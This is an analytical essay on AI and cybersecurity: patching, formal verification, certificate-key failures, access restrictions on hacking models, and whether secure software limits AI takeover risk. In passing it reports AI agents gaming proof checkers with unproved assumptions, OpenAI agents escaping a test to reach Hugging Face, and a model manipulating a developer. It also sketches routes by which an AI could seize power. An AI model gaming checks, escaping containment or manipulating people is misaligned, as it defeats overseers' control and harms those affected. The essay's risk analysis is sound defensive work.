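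Undercounting affects every year, so it cannot by itself explain a change between years. It would hide a real increase only if AI also made attacks harder to detect or if the additional victims were organisations that rarely investigate. Public records also omit flaws that AI finds and cloud companies fix in their own systems without announcing them. On the current evidence, exploitation has risen only moderately. The PHP episode is poor evidence that the danger was small, because many owners had disconnected or protected their servers before attackers could reach them.

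### Small targets and slow updaters

Attackers leave many serious flaws unused. Google rated 131 newly published vulnerabilities as high risk in January 2026 and 350 in August. If the number rose steadily, the total for the eight months was about 1,900. Google saw attackers exploit 75 high-risk vulnerabilities in that time, equal to about 4 percent of that total. Some of the others may be impractical to exploit, but attackers may also have lacked the time to develop exploits or already had enough victims.

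If the labour required limits how many of these flaws attackers exploit, they will exploit more as labour gets cheaper. Having to adapt an exploit to each server may have held back attacks on PHP, and AI agents could take over this kind of tedious technical work.

Cheap labour also makes smaller targets worth attacking. Suppose an attempt on a small company succeeds 5 percent of the time. If each attempt takes $5,000 of a skilled person's time, the attacker profits on average only when a success brings in more than $100,000. If an AI makes the same attempt for $200, a success has to bring in only more than $4,000. The $200 figure is plausible because GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's hardened network cost $168, although real networks may require more attempts.

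Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organisations" for those that rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They expect AI to bring these organisations more attackers and to let attackers build exploits sooner. Matching today's best defenders would then not be enough, because these organisations would have less time to install patches.

Some owners are far behind on PHP updates. Of the roughly 43 million services whose PHP version was visible in late October, about 24 million ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supports. The most common version, on 6.7 million services, had received its last update four years earlier. Some of these sites belong to people who rent space on a shared server and have to wait for the hosting company to update PHP.

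### Tolerating failure, and automatic patching

AI systems make mistakes, which arguably favours attackers, because a failed attack does them less harm than a failed patch does a defender. If an AI has a 1 percent chance of breaking into any one company, it has an 87 percent chance of breaking into at least one of 200. If a company lets an AI write and install 200 patches a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage, the company has an 87 percent chance of at least one outage that year. Keeping that chance below 10 percent would require a failure rate of no more than about one patch in 1,900. The same AI may therefore be reliable enough for attackers years before defenders are willing to use it for patching.

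Defenders can, however, limit the damage from their mistakes. They can test a patch on a copy of the system, install it on a few machines first and undo it if something breaks. A failed patch then causes a brief local problem instead of a general outage. Attackers, by contrast, can't undo an attempt that has alerted their target. But testing takes time, and a week-long trial would leave most machines open to an exploit that takes six hours to build, so automatic patching works best when the trial also lasts only hours.

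AI can already help write fixes, as Anthropic's business customers found when they used Claude to repair their own code. For PHP, the harder problem was deciding which change was safe for millions of existing programs. AI tools helped check the reports and reproduce the attacks, but people assessed the reports and decided on the repair. Generating code faster would probably not have settled the disagreement that delayed the project from 2024 onward.

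Automatic installation would have immediately fixed about 8.8 million (27 percent) of the 32.4 million services that were vulnerable on 26 October, because they only needed to move to a finished official release. Most of the others needed an upgrade to a newer version of PHP, which can break the website, or a fix from another supplier. AI might eventually make those upgrades cheaper by rewriting old website code, but someone would still have to start the work on sites that nobody maintains.

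A filter that blocks malicious requests before they reach the server can protect a site that hasn't been updated. Cloudflare developed such protection in the hours before the PHP announcement. Filters can miss variations of an attack, and PHP's developers warned that only an update would fully fix the flaws. But a filter can give owners more time if they need days to install the update.

Wider use of automatic updates would also let developers give less warning before releasing a fix. PHP gave advance notice so that people could be ready to install the update themselves, but attackers also learned from it that something valuable was coming. Hindustan Times describes the difficulty as how to spread news of fixes without tipping off enemies. If most machines updated themselves within an hour, developers could release a fix unannounced, and attackers would have few targets left by the time they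 understood it. But those machines would all install updates from the same source, and an attacker who took control of that source could reach them just as quickly.

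## Whether software can be made unhackable, and what that would stop

Instead of patching flaws one by one, developers can use formal verification, or machine-checked proof, to rule out whole classes of them before release.

Programmers have proved some small programs free of certain flaws, so unhackable software already exists in one narrow sense. Whether they could do the same for all important software depends mostly on cost. Even if they did, attackers could still get in by other means, such as a stolen password or a hardware fault.

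### From a specification to a checked proof

Suppose a program stores ten numbers in positions 0 to 9, and a user can ask for the number in any position. If the program doesn't check the request, someone who asks for position 5,000 may receive whatever the computer has stored there, perhaps part of a password. The programmer therefore adds a bounds check, which makes the program return an error for any position outside 0 to 9.

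The specification is that no request can make the program read outside the ten positions. The proof has two cases. If a request passes the check, the position is between 0 and 9, so the program reads inside the list. If it fails, the program reads nothing. Every request either passes or fails, so the specification holds. A program called a proof checker tests each step against the rules of logic and confirms that the argument has no gaps.

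Now suppose the programmer writes "at most 10" instead of "less than 10". The proof fails, because a request for position 10 passes the check but falls outside the list. A tester who never tried 10 would miss the mistake. If the position is a 64-bit number, trying every value at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years, but the proof covers them all in two cases.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) compares checking to confirming that something is a needle after someone else has found it in a haystack, and says a proof checker is about 300 lines of Python. People therefore don't have to trust whoever wrote the code and the proof, even if it was a misaligned AI, as long as they trust the checker, the specification, and the proof's assumptions about how the computer behaves.

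Rice's theorem, published in 1953, can seem to make all this impossible, because it shows that no method can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and read outside its memory only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture, a problem from the eighteenth century. A method that could judge every program would have to settle this problem and every other one that can be written as a search.

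But defenders do not have to judge every program. They can write code in a form that makes the proof manageable, for instance with loops that clearly end, and rewrite any part they cannot prove. The theorem would be a bigger obstacle if they had to certify whatever software other people gave them. Old code written without a proof in mind is hard to verify for the same reason, and replacing it may be easier.

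### seL4 and the HACMS trials

The best-known verified program is seL4. It is a kernel, the core part of an operating system, which controls which programs can use which parts of the machine. In 2009, its developers finished proving that about 8,700 lines of C code met their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on general tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the kernel, and work on the proof found another 144.

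The developers later proved that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. For some processors, they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translates one into the other.

All these proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the startup code is correct. They also assume that something else controls the devices that can write to memory without going through the kernel. They don't cover secrets that leak through the time an operation takes. A kernel also does little by itself, and most of the software that people use with it, such as network software and device drivers, has no comparable proof.

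DARPA tested this approach in the 2010s in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In one trial, an unmanned helicopter's mission computer ran the seL4 kernel. Professional hackers were given control of one part of the computer and tried to reach the parts that controlled the flight, but could not. Much of the helicopter's software had not been fully proved correct, but the kernel kept the parts separate, so a break-in to one did not spread to the others.

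In *flexHEG*, a talk about secure hardware, Davidad claims that HACMS showed software can be built with no exploitable bugs. The helicopter trial alone can't show that, because hackers may miss a flaw. The proofs are much stronger evidence, but only for the parts and properties they cover.

Researchers looking for bugs in verified software have also found them mostly outside the proved parts. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, they found errors in the unproved parts but, after about six years of computing time, no case in which the proved part produced wrong code. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Most were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified software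 around it, where the proof relied on a false assumption.

These studies suggest that proofs work, and that attackers will look for flaws the proofs don't cover. But the studies covered only a few systems. The people who build verified software are also unusually careful, and their care probably explains some of the difference between verified and ordinary code.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification is still rare because it takes so much skilled labour. AI could change this by writing both the code and the proof, while a person writes only the specification. Tegmark calls this "vericoding", as opposed to "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary language and accepts what the AI writes.

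In November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI succeeded on 82 percent of vericoding tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) and include every task that at least one of nine models solved. The table also gives the best single model's results.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
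|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Dafny does best partly because an automatic solver completes many routine steps. Verus also uses a solver, for Rust programs, but its proofs have to deal with details of real machines, such as numbers too large for the space reserved for them. In Lean, the model has to write more of the proof itself, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use Lean mainly for mathematics.

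The tasks were small, and most needed fewer than 100 lines of code. Models usually produced plausible code but struggled to prove it correct, and longer solutions failed more often. Most tasks allowed only five attempts, so the same models might score higher with more time.

Tegmark also reported that success at proving existing code had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. The 68 percent is the best single model's score in 2024, but the 96 percent counts tasks solved by any of several newer models. The best single newer model scored 89 percent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the test uses Dafny programs with the hints that guide the solver removed. The model has to restore enough of them for the proof to succeed. This improvement is real progress on a useful task, but the task is not the same as proving a large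 program from scratch.

By 2026, researchers were testing AI on larger projects. *KVerus* (2026), a system that helps models write proofs for Rust code, succeeded on 51 percent of tasks drawn from whole projects. It also verified 23 functions in CortenMM, part of an experimental operating system, that had no proof before. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 to prove lemmas, the intermediate results used to build larger proofs. It proved every lemma they chose without expert help, including all 318 in one library. Earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight of those. The library is public, so the model may have seen some of its proofs during training, and its human developers had already divided the problem into lemmas.

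Models still have trouble when they must do that planning themselves. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 projects with 2,705 specifications and asked them to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects. Ten of the other 16 were too hard for every agent, even when the researchers supplied working code and asked only for the proofs. On these ten, agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building shared lemmas. They also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

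Models also look for shortcuts. Bursuc and colleagues had to block attempts to get around the checker, such as inserting an instruction to take an unproved claim as true. Ye and colleagues had their grader reject any proof that relied on an assumption the agent had added. These tricks are easy to block once people know about them, but they matter if the AI that writes the proofs may be misaligned.

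### Whether the defender wins in the end

Davidad argues that if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, the defender wins in software, because a correct proof rules out every flaw it covers. If a program is proven never to read outside its memory, even an attacker a million times more intelligent cannot find an input that makes it do so.

Proofs can also stop attacks that nobody has imagined. For example, an online service that adds positive numbers might have a proof that it only ever returns positive numbers. If an attacker found a new way to make the service run the attacker's own code, they could make it return zero. The proof rules that out, so no such method can exist, even though the specification does not mention hacking. The same argument works for any specification that forbids something the attacker's code could do.

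This is a great advantage over ordinary security work, where defenders try to list every kind of attack. The proof must cover the whole system, though, and describe the machine accurately. It also doesn't rule out attacks that leave the results unchanged. For example, an attacker might learn a secret from how long the service takes to answer, even if every answer is positive and correct.

Davidad limits his claim to software and to the long run. He acknowledges that attackers could still tamper with equipment before delivery or use electromagnetic and physical attacks on hardware. He also thinks much work remains, such as writing and verifying drivers that would let seL4 use Nvidia's AI chips. He thinks no new discovery is needed to show that unhackable software is possible, and that AI should make it much cheaper to build.

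### What a correct program leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something important. In one of Vero's examples, a small banking program must give every new account a balance of zero. A program that deleted every other customer's account whenever someone opened a new one would meet this specification. Vero prevents such results by applying several specifications to each function, but someone still has to think of them all.

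Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from other languages. The projects in Vero average about 63 specifications each. If each specification had an independent 9 percent chance of being too weak, 99.7 percent of projects would contain at least one weak specification. Experts who write specifications for important software should do better, because AI models produced many of the ones in the sample, and not every weak specification lets an attacker in. Even so, as AI takes over more of the proving, mistakes in specifications will probably make up a larger share of the remaining flaws.

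Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical interference changes data stored in neighbouring rows. The attacker can alter another program's memory without permission to write to it, so a proof that assumes memory keeps its contents no longer applies. Designers can add error correction or include the fault in their model of the machine, but only once they know about it. The argument about unimagined attacks is therefore weaker for hardware, whose behaviour depends on physics rather than a written definition.

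Davidad thinks defenders could secure hardware too, though he is less sure of this. His flexHEG proposal would surround a processor with sensors that detect tampering and devices that generate noise to hide its electromagnetic signals. If someone broke in, the processor would permanently disable itself. He divides the design into six parts and says engineers have not solved all of them.

Using stolen login details is simpler for an attacker. A verified program that gives files to anyone with the right password will give them to a thief who has it. Verification also doesn't stop a caller from persuading an employee to approve a payment or reset an account. Administrators also make mistakes in settings, which proofs of the software usually do not cover. The OpenAI models that took over the Zero Energy simulation got past its defences through a misconfigured router.

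Attackers can also get in through old equipment. Many cheap internet-connected devices lack the hardware to keep programs apart, and they stop getting updates after a few years. Attackers usually look for the weakest machine that leads to their goal, so verified servers help less if a forgotten camera on the same network can reach them. Replacing such devices takes money and labour even if the new software is free.

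### What it would cost

By one estimate, seL4 cost $350 to $400 per line of code. At $400 a line, verifying the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost $16 billion. The world may have about 500 billion lines of software, though this is little more than a guess, and verifying them all would cost $200 trillion. The true cost could be higher, because the work seems to grow faster than the size of the program.

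If AI cut the cost per line by 99 percent, the Linux figure would fall to $160 million, which a single large technology company could afford, but the figure for all software would still be $2 trillion. AI is also adding to the amount of code, and much of the new code comes from people who do not check it carefully.

Defenders could get much of the benefit without verifying everything. A verified kernel can isolate old programs from one another, as it did on the HACMS helicopter, and programmers can first verify the parts that check passwords or read data from strangers. Tegmark's group is working on one such target, the messaging app Signal. Partial verification is far more realistic than verifying all software, but attackers could still break into individual programs.

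Companies also have little commercial reason to pay for security. Customers can rarely tell which of two products is more secure, and a company that takes twice as long to build a secure one may lose them to a faster rival. A published proof might help, because experts could check it themselves. But most customers wouldn't know whether its specification covered what they cared about.

### The weak certificate keys

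In October 2026, a researcher who uses the name Wayne found a serious flaw in the system browsers use to confirm a website's identity. A browser trusts a site whose certificate is signed with the private key of a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites. Eight keys belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra were so weak that anyone could work them out in under a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

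Each key should have been a random number of about 116 digits. All eight were smaller than 256, and one was 4. An attacker only had to try each number until one matched the public certificate. With that key, the attacker could forge a certificate for any website, such as a bank's, and impersonate the site to anyone whose traffic the attacker could intercept.

A browser with a perfect proof of correctness would still have accepted the forgery. Its specification would require it to trust certificates signed with the keys of approved authorities, and the signature would be valid. Verifying the browser could have helped only if the specification had also required it to reject weak keys.

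However, a programming error weakened the keys. *eMudhra security incident* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that eMudhra had generated them correctly. Its engineers then wrote a short Python script to practise moving the keys to equipment in other countries, and the script cut off most of each number when it read the keys back. Trying to prove that the script always returned the key it received would have exposed the error, but few people would think to verify a script they wrote for a single job.

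The weak copies of the keys had almost the same labels as the originals, and staff then mistakenly sent the copies for certification. Nobody tested their strength or compared them with the originals, and either check would have revealed the problem. The certificates passed two audit cycles. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the keys in the 17 months before Wayne reported them.

Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of his report, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. But many apps, servers and devices have no reliable way to detect that an authority has withdrawn a certificate. Some command-line tools on Macs needed a manual fix, according to Hindustan Times. eMudhra thought Wayne might have used AI to find the keys. If so, AI can also help defenders find mistakes that software proofs would miss, as long as someone thinks to look for them.

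### How much secure software would reduce the risk from AI

Security specialists and people who study AI risk have disagreed sharply about how much safer the world would be if people removed nearly all vulnerabilities from important software, replaced most old software (including in devices), and solved the hardware problems.

People who expect unhackable software to help a lot often imagine an AI that might be better than people at writing and programming but worse at physical work, as current systems are. Hacking would be one of its best ways to gain power. Without it, the AI would have to rely more on the physical world, where experiments take time and people have more chances to notice what it is doing. Defenders can also start proving software secure now, because a proof about a program holds whatever kind of AI attacks it.

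Secure software could also give developers more time in two situations. If a leading developer paused because its next model looked dangerous, secure software could stop a thief from stealing the unfinished model and running it. It could also stop a misaligned AI from escaping a test before its developer discovered the misalignment. Such escapes are a realistic concern, since OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test that was supposed to isolate them. Both cases involve a fairly small number of systems inside AI companies, which would be much easier to secure than the whole internet. The extra time helps only if the developer uses it to make the AI safer.

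The sceptics' strongest argument is that a sufficiently capable AI could persuade people to give it what it wanted, without hacking anything. They also doubt that better security would make much difference. They think an AI that can hack as well as the rest of humanity combined will defeat any defences that people are likely to install widely, and that a much weaker AI probably could not cause a catastrophe without human help.

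This dilemma leaves out proofs, which do not weaken as the attacker improves, and AIs with human help, which could still be very dangerous. But it does identify the crux, which is that secure software matters most if there is a period when AIs are excellent hackers but cannot yet get what they want by other means. If that period lasted only weeks, a project to replace the world's software would finish far too late.

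Verified software could even backfire by protecting a rogue AI's computers, which people might need to hack to stop it. Davidad's hardware proposal addresses this by letting an authority block certain computations on a chip regardless of what its owner wants. Governments would have to agree on who controls the blocking, and an AI that captured the authority would gain the same power.

### Whether layers of defence can make up for flaws

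Sceptics and optimists disagree partly about whether security has to be nearly perfect. Sceptics argue that it does, because a capable AI needs to find only one weak point. Optimists reply that modern systems have layers, so an attacker who breaks into one program no longer automatically controls the machine. A tool such as SELinux can restrict even programs that run with an administrator's rights.

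Sceptics with experience of breaking into systems find this unconvincing. They point out that many administrators turn SELinux off because it is inconvenient, and that it runs inside the very large Linux kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can defeat it. An attacker may not need the whole machine, since someone who wants a company's customer records can stop after breaking into the database. In the sceptics' experience, skilled testers with enough time and no restrictions almost always reach their target in a real organisation.

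The two sides often mean different things by layered defence. Some layers only slow an attacker down to give people time to notice and respond. These lose much of their value if an AI can get through in minutes, and an automatic response fast enough to keep up might need an AI of similar ability. Other layers can each stop an attack completely, so an attacker has to defeat every one. Speed alone doesn't help against these, but they offer much less protection if they all depend on the same kernel.

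Verification would strengthen the layers that can stop an attack completely. In the HACMS trial, the hackers were already inside one layer, and the verified kernel stopped them from going further. The sceptics' experience comes mostly from organisations that have no such barrier, so it is better evidence about present security than about what is possible. The trial, in turn, is weak evidence about an ordinary office network, because staff there constantly need to move information between systems and each connection is a possible route for an attacker.

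### Routes that need no hacking

An AI could persuade people to act for it by pretending to be a manager, offering useful advice in return for favours, or convincing them that its cause is just. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer during UK AISI's test, even though its task was technical. Organisations can make persuasion harder by requiring two people to approve dangerous actions, but both may believe the same story.

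An AI could also buy what it needs, from computing power to whole companies, through ordinary transactions. Banks and cloud providers could check who their customers are, but the AI could pay a person to open an account.

Many AIs will not need to ask for access to email, payments and company software, because their users will give it to them. A verified system would carry out whatever those permissions allow. Verification can still limit the damage if people choose the permissions carefully. For example, people could make a shopping assistant use a payment system that provably rejects any order the user has not approved. To place an unwanted order, the assistant would then have to deceive the user into approving it, which a proof about the payment system cannot prevent.

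Finally, an AI could use physical force, through robots or through people who obey it. It could seize a data centre, threaten the staff who hold the passwords, or cut the power to a rival's machines. With good enough robots, it might build its own computers in a remote place, and then it would not need to break into anyone else's. Current systems are far from being able to do this alone. But people with weapons can already do most of it, so an AI that could recruit or pay them would not need better robots.

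## How the level of security changes the comparison between one AI and many

Better security stops less skilled attackers first, so it can change whether one very capable AI or many moderately capable ones would do more damage. No published study has measured this, so the comparison below is a thought experiment with invented numbers. Its main use is to show which assumptions determine the answer.

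### Two attackers and three levels of security

Suppose there are 10,000 organisations, and 100 of them run important systems such as power grids, payment networks and AI companies' servers. In one month, the very capable AI can attack 1,000 organisations once each, starting with the important ones. The weaker AIs have different owners and make 20,000 attempts between them, two on each organisation. They can make more attempts because weaker models can be much cheaper to run. Two models that AISI tested differed in price about 70-fold.

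Against weak security, the very capable AI succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts and the weaker AIs in 30 percent. Against a hardened system, the very capable AI succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, and the weaker AIs never succeed because they cannot do one of the steps. Against near-flawless security, the rates are 0.1 percent and zero. Each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

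| Security | Attacker | Organisations reached | Main limit | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak everywhere | One very capable AI | 900, including 90 important ones | The number of attacks it can run | It cannot run many more copies |
| Weak everywhere | Many weaker AIs | 5,100, including 51 important ones | Unreliable attempts | They do not pool what they gain |
| Important systems hardened | One very capable AI | 830, including 20 important ones | Strong defences at the core | One important system is enough for a catastrophe |
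| Important systems hardened | Many weaker AIs | About 5,000, none of them important | A step they cannot do | Suppliers offer no way into the core |
| Near-flawless everywhere | One very capable AI | About 1 | Almost no usable flaws | It cannot persuade people to let it in |
| Near-flawless everywhere | Many weaker AIs | None | No flaws they can use | Users do not give them dangerous permissions |

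These numbers describe what each attacker could reach if it tried. How likely it is to try depends on its aims and on the people who use it.

When security is weak everywhere, the weaker AIs reach more than five times as many organisations as the very capable AI. Extra skill helps little against easy targets because at best it raises the success rate from 30 to 100 percent. One attempt by the very capable AI therefore achieves at most about as much as three by the weaker AIs, which make 20 times as many attempts. The very capable AI would overtake them only if it could run enough copies to make about 5,700 attempts a month.

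Together, 1,000 weaker AIs break into more organisations than the very capable AI, but if they share the break-ins equally, each controls about five organisations while the very capable AI controls 900. The weaker AIs therefore pose a greater risk of theft and extortion on a huge scale, but a smaller risk of a takeover unless they work together.

Some attacks on poorly protected systems already need little human skill. TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'* describes an attacker known as JadePuffer, whose AI agent broke into a vulnerable server, collected login details, moved to other machines and encrypted 1,300 database records for ransom.

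Once people harden the important systems, the weaker AIs can no longer get into them, however often they try. The very capable AI still gets into 20 of them. OpenAI's older and newer models differed in this way on the Zero Energy simulation. If one important system is enough for a catastrophe, the single AI is now the greater danger, although it has far fewer victims than the weaker AIs.

Attackers could still reach the important systems through the weakly secured remainder. Suppose each important system relies on five ordinary suppliers of its own, and one in ten supplier break-ins opens a route to the system. The weaker AIs would then reach about 23 of the 100 important systems. The very capable AI could use these routes and also attack directly, so it would reach about half. Hardening the core therefore keeps weaker attackers out only if it also covers the core's connections to everyone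 else.

Near-flawless security makes hacking almost useless to both a single powerful AI and many ordinary ones, so they would have to attack in other ways. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to target users, exploit loopholes that a system's designers did not foresee, and manipulate the AIs that defenders use. A very capable AI might be more persuasive, but many ordinary AIs would have more permissions to misuse.

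AI can also help defend these routes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### How long defenders have

Defenders who get a capable model months before attackers get one as good can use the head start to fix flaws. For each flaw, they have to find it, repair it and install the repair before attackers catch up. Project Glasswing relies on such a head start, but mainly for large companies and widely used software, so even if it works, it will probably harden important systems and leave the rest weak.

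The head start ends when an open-weight model catches up, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can withdraw the copies they have downloaded. It may end sooner if attackers steal a closed model or find a way around its filters.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in its summary *Open-weight models* that the lag in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026. The difference was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On hacking, Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. That summer, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months for earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so it is unclear whether the lag has recently grown.

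It is also unclear whether open-weight models are further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched the hacking ability of a closed model released four months earlier but the general ability of one released six months earlier.

The lag also depends on the task. According to figures from Z.ai in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program using a description of a known flaw. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a complete exploit, GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4 percent, compared with 78 percent for Mythos 5. The near-tie on CyberGym is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 has caught up, because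 Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the best models may have almost reached the test's maximum score.

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, an older Anthropic model. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Anthropic had unveiled Mythos Preview only about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

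*How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate how far open-weight models lag by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months could then be closer to eight. However, private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may serve a degraded version and make the gap look too large.

Even eight months is short compared with the time some repairs take. As of May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic reported that month that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, but an average based on finished repairs would leave out the slowest ones.

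Anthropic's later totals are less hopeful. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch, and maintainers had recently been patching about 100 a month. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than three and a half years, or almost two even if only half of the flaws need a repair. Users would then still have to install the patches.

Attackers with an older model can also learn from the fixes for flaws that a better model finds. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the source code before they release it to users. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that these exploits needed only one click from the victim. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to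 the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

Attackers and defenders may have to race to find bugs again with each new model. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says each round of searching Firefox with a Claude model left fewer and subtler bugs, yet the newest model, Mythos 5.2, roughly doubled its predecessor's bug-discovery figures, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Defenders who have fixed the bugs found with one model would therefore need early access to the next one too.

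### Who should have access

Anthropic and OpenAI give defenders a head start by restricting access to their best hacking models. Anthropic sells one model in two versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Organisations have to apply for full access to Mythos. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block high-risk requests, such as building exploits, and an older model answers those.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has several levels of access. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the level for authorised work such as exploit development. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to all approved customers at that level.

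Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 only temporarily, and planned to publish the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Anthropic's figures from May, repairing a flaw took two weeks on average, not counting the time needed to find it or install the patch.

The case for restricting access to AI is strongest for its ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic limited Mythos Preview largely because it could combine flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI combined results from about 15 tests and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.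 If access to the model were broad, attackers might find many of these flaws before users had the patches.

Restricting access to a powerful model does less to keep flaws hidden, because weaker public models can find some of the same ones. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested eight small or cheap models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery by Mythos Preview. All eight recognised it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

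Fort works for AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws. His test was much easier than a real search because he gave the models the faulty piece of code, so they did not have to decide where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* stresses that the test did not show that a cheap model could search a large program and find the same flaws.

The small models also raised many false alarms. Fort later gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each. Only one recognised that the code was safe in all three runs, and three reported a flaw in all three. Such errors matter more in a large search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and five of them contain a flaw. A model that flags all five, along with 10 percent of the sound functions, also produces about 1,000 false alarms. Fort agrees that such a model needs a larger system around it to filter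 out the false alarms.

Some public models are much stronger than those in Fort's test. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that British testers found the two models comparable and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that the version Glasswing partners received was much better at building exploits. Epoch AI is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because the partners also spent far more money on searching. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which other AI tools had already examined, and raised four false alarms.

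Critics also argue that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Security professionals complain that they cannot use the best models freely, while criminals can run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* Anthropic's researchers removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

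Vetting also has to be strict enough to stop attackers without excluding useful defenders. Max Justicz, who runs the technical side of a robotics company and looks for flaws as a hobby, told Fernholz that he joined Daybreak Blue, a lower level of OpenAI's programme, by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He then found a severe flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. A stricter check might have excluded him, but a criminal might pass this one with a stolen licence.

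Open access has helped defenders in at least one emergency. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article responds that a ransomware group can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. Both points fit the comparison above, because open models help organisations with skilled staff and expose those without.

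On balance, the case for restricting exploit development is stronger than the case for restricting the search for flaws. Anthropic already separates the two to some extent by letting its business customers scan their code with Mythos 5.2, through a product called Claude Security, without joining the vetting programme. The separation has a drawback, though, because a working exploit is often the quickest way to convince a maintainer that a flaw is real.

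Restricting the strongest model to a few organisations moves the world closer to the single-AI scenario, because fewer outsiders can match or check it. Opening it to everyone increases the number of capable attackers, and the organisations with the weakest security are likely to suffer first.

### The cost of relying on one model

Defenders who all use the best available model also miss the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and the defenders' model finds 80 percent of them. The other 200 stay open for everyone who uses the program. An attacker whose model also finds 80 percent, independently of the defenders' model, would find 160 of those. If defenders add a second independent model that is equally good, 40 flaws stay open, and an attacker with a third would find 32 of them.

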